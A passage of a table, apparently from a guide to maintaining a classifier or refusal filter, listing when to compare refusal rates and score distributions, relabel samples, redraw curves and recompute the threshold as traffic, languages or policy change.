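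| Every week | Compare the refusal rate and the distribution of scores with those at launch. Neither needs labels. |
| Every quarter, or when the weekly figures move | Label a new sample, estimate the base rate again and redraw the curve. Replace stored prompts that no longer resemble the traffic. |
| When a new language, input format or group of users arrives | Label a separate sample and draw a separate curve, because a good average can hide a bad score for the new group. |
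| When the policy or the costs change | Relabel a sample under the new policy, or recompute t and read the existing curve at the new value. |
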